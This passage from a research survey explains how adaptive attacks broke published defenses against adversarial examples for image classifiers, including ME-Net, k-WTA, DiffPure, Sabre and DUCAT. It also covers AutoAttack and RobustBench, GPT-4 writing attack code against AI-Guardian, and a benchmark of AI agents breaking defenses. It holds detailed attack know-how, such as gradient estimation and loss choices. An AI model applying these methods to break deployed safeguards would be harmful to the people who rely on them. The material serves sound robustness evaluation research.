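None of the attacks required a technique that the defenses' authors lacked, but the authors often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defense without adapting it to their own. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with an algorithm that has no usable gradient. Its authors handled the missing gradient with BPDA and restarted the attack several times, but never averaged the gradient over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random patterns at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10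 fell from 35% to 15%.

### Six themes and a consistent loss

Tramèr and colleagues group their attacks under six themes, with a general rule to stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent:

- Attack the whole defense. An attacker who leaves out a pre-processing step is optimizing against a different model.
- Find the parts that matter. A complicated defense may depend on one or two components, and an attack on those alone is simpler and often stronger.
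- Choose an objective that is easy to optimize. One detector rejects images whose logits shift too much under added noise. The evaluators pushed each image's logits toward those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise, and the detector caught none of the results. Its designers had reported catching 71.4%.
- Use a consistent loss function, one for which a higher loss always means a stronger attack.
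- Try several search methods. Where the gradient is jagged, an attack that only reads the model's outputs can beat one that follows gradients.
- Train against strong attacks. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak.

An inconsistent loss is a different fault from gradient masking. Under masking, the attacker may be maximizing the right quantity, but the search can't reach the maximum. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may end at an image that doesn't fool the defense, so more steps and restarts won't necessarily help.

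One of the thirteen defenses failed even though Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to survive, since its authors seemed to have done everything right. It attaches ten detectors to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one per class. Adversarial training teaches each detector to give low scores to altered images of other classes. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the defense rejects the image if the dog detector's score is too low.

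The authors' own attack worked in two stages. It altered the image until the classifier got it wrong, and then raised the highest score among all detectors except the one for the true class $y$:

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the image is a cat, the classifier now labels it "dog", and the truck detector has the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack uses its remaining budget to make the image look more like a truck. This raises the loss, but the dog detector's score may not change, and the defense rejects the image.

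The evaluators corrected the attack by choosing the wrong label in advance. For each of the nine wrong labels, they altered the image until the classifier chose that label by a small margin, then raised only the score of that label's detector. They ran 100 PGD steps for each label and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

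A second version of the defense drops the classifier and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. Its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than PGD adversarial training achieves without any detectors. Tramèr and colleagues did not think they could reduce it much further, because doubling the attack steps and adding ten restarts removed only about one more percentage point, and nothing in the defense's simple design suggested gradient masking.

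### k-Winners-Take-All

Most masking is an accident. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) set out to invalidate the gradient on purpose. Their networks replace the usual activation function, which each layer applies to its units' outputs, with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(u)_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

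In the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can alter which units win, and each switch makes the network's output jump.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with k-WTA and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They also tried examples transferred from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The designers did not try any attack that queries the defended network for its scores or labels, and they ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps.

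The evaluators began with the obvious test, PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down during the attack, which seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss close to some test images. It stayed almost flat, flipped to a new level, and stayed flat again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus is correct there but does not reflect the jump at its edge.

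A staircase shows why the attacker can still recover a direction. If each step is 0.001 wide and 0.01 high, the slope on any step is zero, but the staircase as a whole rises at a rate of 10. Comparing the heights 0.03 to the left and 0.03 to the right of a point gives the correct rate because the comparison spans many steps. The difference is 0.6 over a distance of 0.06, which is 10.

For an image with thousands of values, a standard estimate of this kind uses random changes $\delta_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

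$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[ L(x+\delta_j, y) - L(x-\delta_j, y) \big]\, \delta_j$$

If adding $\delta_j$ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the estimate leans toward $\delta_j$, and a larger difference makes it lean further. Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as finite differences over a larger region, although their printed formula averages gradients at the perturbed points. They took 100 steps with 20,000 random changes per step, or two million perturbed copies of each image, and set $\sigma$ to the full budget of 8/255.

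The attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 13.1% to 0% and the adversarially trained one's from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adding k-WTA therefore made adversarial training ineffective, presumably because the attack used in training stalled on the same plateaus and rarely produced strong examples to learn from. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, another k-WTA network scores 18.50% under the standard AutoAttack test and 7.40% under a further attack.

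### Defenses that do extra work on every input

Some later defenses run an optimization for each image they receive, changing the image or the model before classifying it. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None improved significantly on an ordinary fixed model, and some made the underlying model less robust while adding computation to every prediction.

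SODEF, a defense of this type, is an example. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured 53.69% accuracy under attack for its underlying classifier alone. Adding SODEF appeared to raise accuracy by about four points, to 57.76%, when the attack computed gradients as SODEF's designers had. When the attack computed them directly, accuracy was 49.28%, more than four points below that of the classifier alone.

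Lee and Kim focused on diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. A defense called DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and classifies the result. The added noise must be strong enough to drown out the attacker's changes but weak enough to preserve the picture's own content.

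Cleaning one image takes many passes through a large network, and computing the gradient directly through all of them often requires an impractical amount of memory. Most evaluators therefore used BPDA, which skips the purifier in the backward pass. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) links this shortcut to the assumption that purification brings an adversarial image close to the clean one. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an equation numerically for the gradient, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the solver.

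Lee and Kim's solution was a shorter stand-in. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and a direct gradient through those steps fits in memory. It isn't the exact gradient of the full defense, but it worked much better than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack changed as follows:

| Defense | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
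|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP (a close relative of diffusion) | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (no diffusion model) | BPDA | 47.18% | 0% |

*DiffAttack* (2023) presents a separately designed attack and reports that it lowered DiffPure from 70.64% to 46.88%, almost the same end point. It puts the best defenses without diffusion at about 65% in the same setting, so DiffPure went from more than five points ahead of them to about 18 points behind.

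Agreement between two attacks is some evidence that neither is badly broken, but *ADBM* (2024) still judges the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. It computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averages over many random draws at each step. Adding more steps or draws did not make the attack more successful, so it was sensible to stop there, though a differently designed attack could still do better.

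After exposing the weak evaluation of DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which cleans the image in several rounds and gradually increases the amount of noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and designed none specifically for it, which left a gap in their own evaluation.

### Sabre

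Sabre appeared in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. It filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found figures in the Sabre paper that no correct test could produce. Sabre's reported accuracy on a set of spoken commands was 83.57% with no attack and 95.40% under a 7-step PGD attack. Its reported accuracy was also about 92.66% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image solid gray.

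The Sabre paper describes the defense as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but its designers had not built an attack specifically for it. They told Carlini that "adaptive" meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and that they had left tailored attacks for future work. They had also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense they knew was broken, without trying the kind of attack that broke it.

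The cause was one line in the test code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA. Sabre's filter already had a usable slope, so the wrapper threw away a good gradient and put a poor one in its place. The standard remedy for gradient masking had caused it. Carlini removed the wrapper and accuracy fell to 0%, as the designers acknowledged. They then released three revisions in turn, and he broke each with another tiny edit:

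| Version of Sabre | Carlini's edit | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Remove the BPDA wrapper | 0% |
| Adds rounding, with a substitute slope that mostly points backward | Add a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | 0% |
| Rounds values to a few fixed levels, so the gradient is zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Removes the rounding | Reverse the sign of the attack's step size | 4% |

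Carlini got the second result on a network he trained himself with the published code, because the designers had not released a trained one. In the last version, he noticed that PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so he tried stepping in the opposite direction. He couldn't explain why the gradient pointed the wrong way. According to Carlini, the designers were unwilling to check the adversarial examples he sent them.

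### When authors attack their own defenses

Recent papers do better than Sabre's, and some include evidence against their own headline figures. Several propose defenses for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short caption for each possible label. CLIP represents each image as a long list of numbers called an embedding.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) proposes a defense that flips and rotates the incoming image to make five copies. If the embeddings of the copies all differ from the original's in the same direction, the defense treats the image as adversarial and shifts its embedding along that direction. Against ordinary PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.94%, compared with 60.20% on unaltered images.

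A defense can't truly be more accurate under attack than on clean images, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Su and Balogh noticed this anomaly in their defense and investigated it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.25% at a budget of 127.5/255, which lets an attacker turn any image solid gray. They explain that ordinary PGD pushes an image directly away from its true label, so the defense can use the change to recover that label. When they switched to an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label, average accuracy over six datasets fell to 35.44%.

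Su and Balogh then built two attacks against their own defense. The first tries to keep the correction from switching on, and it left an average accuracy of 24.25% over another six datasets, only two of which were in the previous set. The second triggers the correction and steers it toward a wrong answer. It left 7.21%, down from 76.67% under ordinary PGD. Su and Balogh call the remaining accuracy nontrivial, and it is higher than the 1.28% that a rival defense kept against an attack tailored to it. But they measured their lead of nearly 50 points over earlier methods under the ordinary attack, and the second tailored attack removes more than nine tenths of the accuracy that produced that lead.

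Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, report a smaller drop. They edit one layer of CLIP so that typical adversarial changes set off a strong internal response, $p(x)$. If the response reaches a threshold $\tau$, the defense adjusts the image before classifying it. On ImageNet, with a budget of only 1/255, the defended model kept 39.6% under ordinary PGD. Their adaptive attack maximizes

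$$L(x', y) - \beta \max\big(p(x') - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

where $L$ is the edited model's classification loss and $\beta$ sets how hard the attack tries to keep the response below the threshold. They tried four values:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

The self-test showed that 39.6% was too high, but it is much weaker evidence that 27.2% is correct. The values of $\beta$ are a factor of ten apart, so a value in between may well do more damage, and the attack takes only ten steps. Its loss also measures the model's error on the image before the adjustment, so it never searches for images that the adjustment would spoil, even though the 2020 study's first piece of advice was to attack the whole defense. Wang and colleagues ran the adaptive test only on ImageNet, and their headline average of 52.3% over 16 datasets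 comes from ordinary PGD.

Authors are also unlikely to attack their own defenses as hard as they could. Carlini observed in a 2020 commentary that someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because the result would be hard to publish. He doesn't suspect bad faith, but good attacks take time, and authors have little reason to spend it making their own papers worse. A large drop in accuracy under the authors' own attack is therefore more informative than a small one, which may reflect either a strong defense or a weak attack.

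Räber and colleagues made a more determined effort to test a claim from one of Räber's earlier papers, that compressing and rebuilding an image removes adversarial changes. They attacked through the compressor's real gradient, through BPDA, through a network trained to imitate the compressor, and in two other ways. With JPEG compression, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.24% at 8/255. With compressors that fill in realistic detail, it stayed as high as about 21%. They attribute this to the realism and argue that masking isn't the cause, but they present the result more as a challenge to attackers than as a finished defense. That caution is reasonable, since most of their attacks ran for only ten steps.

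A self-test also covers only the attacker its authors had in mind. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) considers attackers who can't see the model's weights but can use its output scores to improve an adversarial image. An earlier defense, AAA, distorts the scores so that progress sometimes looks like failure. Fu and colleagues beat it by reversing direction whenever the attack stalled, which cut AAA's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. They then proposed a more jagged distortion and reported that it held up against adaptive attacks of this kind. Neither defense changes the label the model gives any image, so every adversarial example remains, and Fu and colleagues say their method doesn't hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

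### Did the evaluators pick easy targets?

A skeptic might object that researchers who break defenses choose the ones that look breakable. That objection applies to Sabre, whose paper contained impossible figures. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about defenses that were tested better.

The complaint is harder to sustain against the larger studies. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and reported the two claims they could not refute. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected, whatever the outcome. They allowed only one defense per idea, which kept them from counting a single popular mistake many times, although they found afterward that some of the thirteen defenses failed in similar ways. They also included at least one defense they expected not to break.

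Peer review let some weak defenses through by luck, though. Carlini estimated that each of these conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers, with too few reviewers able to judge them. The evaluators also chose defenses they considered interesting. The failure of all thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. It does show that a robustness figure could not be trusted just because the authors had run an adaptive attack and a leading conference had accepted the paper.

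## Can a standard or automated test expose a weak defense?

Researchers who attack their own defense must choose the attack, tune it and decide when to stop, and each choice can make the defense look stronger than it is. A fixed test removes those choices. The usual one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

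### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Croce and Hein traced many poor evaluations to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a long attack may be barely stronger than a short one.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if a whole interval at the same step size produced no new highest loss. After each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

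The cross-entropy loss fails when a network is so confident that its gradient rounds to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 2, the loss is −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves it at −0.25, so inflating a network's logits doesn't mask its gradient.

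AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

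The settings are the same for every network and dataset. A defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough:

| Accuracy under | PGD adversarial training (Mądry) | A defense from Pang's group | A defense from Chan's group | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
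| APGD, DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
| All four | 44.04% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |
| Designers' own test | 47.04% | 31.4% | 15.5% | 52.4% |

Someone who tested the second network with only the cross-entropy attack would report 89.48% for a defense that has no robustness. An attack also needs to keep the best image it finds, but according to *Evaluating the Evaluators*, many attack libraries return the image from the last step, even if an earlier one was better.

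Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on defenses from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of 49 networks without randomness, 48 had lower accuracy than their designers had reported. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight, and one digit classifier fell from 64.25% to 0%. The other network scored 0.03 points higher than its designers had reported using a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients per step. Accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

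The sample leaves out defenses whose authors did not reply or could not supply a model. Even so, a test that was not tailored to any particular defense revealed large errors in about a quarter of the published figures. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not a conclusive one.

### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. They also accept only classifiers on which they expect a fixed test to work, which led them to three rules:

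- **The classifier must have usable gradients.** Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients. Attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a stand-in suited to the defense, which is hard to standardize. This rule excludes thermometer encoding.
- **It must not use randomness.** Averaging over random draws is not always enough, and the noise makes gradient estimates less accurate. The same image may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. This rule excludes random resizing and padding.
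- **It must not run an optimization loop at test time.** Computing a gradient through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and evaluators usually need a loss made by hand for the defense. This rule excludes Defense-GAN.

Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, because they exclude randomized defenses even though randomness can improve robustness and is used in some mathematical proofs of it. They promised to relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses. Until then, a high AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of robustness for a purifier such as DiffPure, which adds random noise, than for an ordinary network.

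The leaderboard has two safeguards for defenses that follow the rules but whose robustness the test still overestimates. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, a sign of gradient masking. The k-Winners-Take-All network prompted this check. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each defense, including with attacks tailored to it.

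### Add-ons that lose their advantage

The two accuracy columns are identical for most networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The largest gaps near the top belong to defenses that add a component to a network somebody else has already hardened. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. SODEF, which earlier evaluators had also found to weaken its underlying classifier, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. In April 2026, RobustBench listed these figures:

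| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| SODEF (neural ODE) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seems to add one to five points under AutoAttack, but each modified network does slightly worse than the original under a tailored attack. The tailored attacks were simple. The attack on MeanSparse is APGD with BPDA, and the attack on SODEF adds examples prepared on the original network and transferred to the modified one. AutoAttack's warning appears for SODEF but not for MeanSparse.

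These errors are small compared with those of 2020, and AutoAttack's result for each of the three networks is within about seven points of the best known figure. But neighboring entries on the leaderboard often differ by less than a point, so an error of two points is enough to make a useless component look like an advance.

### A harmless extra class

A much larger error, discovered in 2026, concerns DUCAT, a defense that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training teaches a network to label an attacked image of a cat as "cat". The researchers found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images failed this requirement whichever version of the training they used, and concluded that the requirement was too strict.

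DUCAT adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. The training label for an ordinary cat image puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat", while the label for an attacked cat image puts most of its weight on "dummy cat". After training, the defense converts any "dummy cat" prediction to "cat".

Adding DUCAT to PGD adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. DUCAT uses no randomness or test-time optimization and has ordinary gradients, so RobustBench's three rules would not exclude it. Its designers had also used AutoAttack to reject a cruder version, which assigned ordinary images entirely to the real classes and attacked images entirely to the dummy classes. That version did very well against 10-step PGD but very badly under AutoAttack.

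Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, show that AutoAttack had been pursuing the wrong goal. It tries to push the true class below any other output:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

Suppose a cat image has logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". The easiest way to meet this condition is to push "dummy cat" above "cat". The attack has then reached its goal, and the defense still answers "cat". With $K$ real classes, where output $y+K$ is the dummy for class $y$, an attacker actually needs

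$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

so that some third output beats both. This is the fault that Tramèr's group called an inconsistent loss, and it now lay in the standard test.

DAWA pushes both outputs down at once. Its loss is

$$\alpha \, L(x', y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x', y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

where $L$ is a cross-entropy loss, rescaled to avoid rounding errors. If "cat" has the higher logit, $\alpha$ is above one half and the attack concentrates on "cat". If "dummy cat" overtakes it, the weight shifts. The constant $c$ controls how sharply. A nearly all-or-nothing switch worked less well, presumably because the attack then keeps pushing down one output while the other recovers.

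Yu and colleagues attacked DUCAT on top of three kinds of adversarial training. The first column of figures comes from DUCAT's designers:

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

In every row, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the one without them. The same holds for all three on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. DAWA lowered the accuracy of the first of these networks more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900, so more computation would not have helped AutoAttack.

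### Programs that assemble attacks

A program can try to adapt the attack to the defense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that combines reusable parts of earlier tailored attacks and searches for the combination that works best against a given defense. In tests on 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them and did about as well or better on the other 14. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) takes a narrower approach and searches for better combinations of the attacks already in AutoAttack.

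Both searches depend on the pieces people supply. If every available loss counts "dummy cat" as a mistake, combining them can't produce the right goal. Somebody has to read the defense and notice that it changes "dummy cat" back to "cat".

### A language model writes the code

Language models can read a defense's description and write attack code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) tried this with GPT-4 on a defense published that year at IEEE S&P, a security conference.

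AI-Guardian depends on three secrets: a set of pixels, a pattern, and a shuffling of the labels. Before classifying an image, the server overwrites those pixels with the pattern. The network has learned to give such images the shuffled labels, for instance "three" for every seven, and the server reverses the shuffle. Attackers know the network's weights but not the secrets, and they may submit images to the server and read the logits. The designers claimed 98% robustness.

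Carlini's attack on the digit version recovers the secrets one at a time:

1. To find the overwritten pixels, submit a black image, then 784 more that each have one pixel changed. If the output stays the same, the server must be overwriting that pixel.
2. To find the shuffle, attack the known network directly. It has learned to switch from "seven" to "three" when it sees a small mark, so that switch is much easier to cause than any other. This step needs no queries to the server.
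3. To find the pattern, start with a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until the attacker's copy gives the same outputs as the server.

An ordinary attack can then target the complete defense. The procedure recovered all three secrets in each of the 100 networks Carlini trained for the test. On the designers' models, it caused 92% of images to receive the label he chose and reduced accuracy to 0%.

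Carlini supplied all the ideas for the attack, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Some of his ideas were wrong. For example, he first tried to recover the pattern without knowing the shuffle, and GPT-4 wrote working code for that too. It made most of its mistakes in the complicated parts of the algorithms, repeated them after he had corrected them, and never asked for clarification. He was sure he could have written the code faster himself.

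AI-Guardian was also an easy target, chosen partly because it looked insecure. Its designers reported that attacks with a budget of twice the full pixel range succeeded less than 30% of the time, and that result is impossible. The experiment shows that a 2023 model could do the programming for an expert, but not that it could have found the attack itself.

### Agents working alone

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can break a defense without a human expert. The model receives the defense's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images so that the defense mislabels them. It may run programs, inspect the results and try again. Scoring needs no human judgment because it only checks whether the defense mislabels each altered image.

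They started with 612,495 research papers and used software to narrow them to 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses. They then checked these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and sufficiently different ideas. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, often because it relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as clean, simple exercises for a course on evaluating robustness.

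The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. This is a stricter requirement for an attack than refuting the designer's claim. In AutoAttack's 2020 test, Mądry's network had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under attack, so it would count as unbroken, just above the 43.57% threshold. The benchmark deliberately includes a few adversarially trained networks, so a perfect score may be impossible.

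General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four stages. In tests from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

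Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a missing gradient with one that added up the pixel values, which was useless for an attack. When a defense's gradient pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the correction. Giving the model a published attack on the defense did not help much either.

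The scores had risen by the time the paper appeared at ICML in July 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported:

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Simplified implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 perform almost equally on the simplified defenses, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real ones. Results on the simplified defenses are therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on a researcher's actual code.

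These scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do in late 2026. No results for 2026 models seem to be public. The logs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026), a survey and testing toolkit, still relies on the March 2025 figures.

### Was the 2020 claim right?

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense.

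The claim has held up well for fixed tests. AutoAttack finds many bad evaluations with little effort, but its design is public before a new defense exists. A designer who keeps whatever scores well against it may unintentionally choose a defense that it fails to break but another attack could. DUCAT's designers, for example, chose the version that AutoAttack could not break after rejecting one that it could.

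That claim was too strong if applied to all software. In 2025, AI agents read other people's code, wrote attacks for it and broke more than a third of the real defenses without human help. Some of those defenses already had published breaks, which the models may have seen in training, but the agents did no better when given an attack paper, which suggests that this mattered little. The agents still did the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues thought essential.

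It is unclear how often an agent can spot a fault like AutoAttack's, where every attack runs correctly but optimizes for the wrong goal. A break by an agent is as conclusive as a break by a person, since anyone can check the altered images. An agent's failure to break a defense is much weaker evidence, because in the 2025 tests it often meant only that the agent could not get the defense to run.

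## How far does adversarial training get, and why does it stop there?

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples has kept most of its claimed accuracy through every re-test. Few defenses have done as well, and almost all of the later ones that held up also use adversarial training.

### One step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimize the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

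$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, finding the change $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the minimization outside. If the defender could bring the whole quantity close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network.

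Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image.
4. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the loss against the original labels.
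5. Compute the gradient of that loss for the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The defender then discards the attacked images. By the time a training image is used again, the weights have changed, and the attack starts from a new random point.

Changing the weights also changes which altered image is worst, and step 5 does not account for this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, guarantees that this omission does no harm if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the network's units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, so the procedure seemed to work anyway.

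### Is it masking gradients?

The formula does not prevent gradient masking. As in one-step training, the network influences the attack it trains against, so it could in principle lower its loss by making PGD miss strong adversarial examples. This apparently happened when adversarial training was combined with k-Winners-Take-All. But masking is harder against a multi-step attack, which starts at a random point and computes a new gradient after every step. A sharp bend in the loss right around the training image is no longer enough to make the attack fail.

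Whether a given network masks its gradients therefore has to be tested. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The attacks ended at maxima about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, yet the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. If the gradients were misleading, some of those runs should have reached a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a rare, isolated maximum could still exist.

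As expected, attacks that do not use the network's own gradients are also less effective. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples made using an ordinary network, only slightly below its 87.3% on clean examples. The gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than any of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks.

### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench results show the method's progress on a single test. All the networks below were attacked on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each under attack. The numbers in a network's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network.

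| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabeled outside images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
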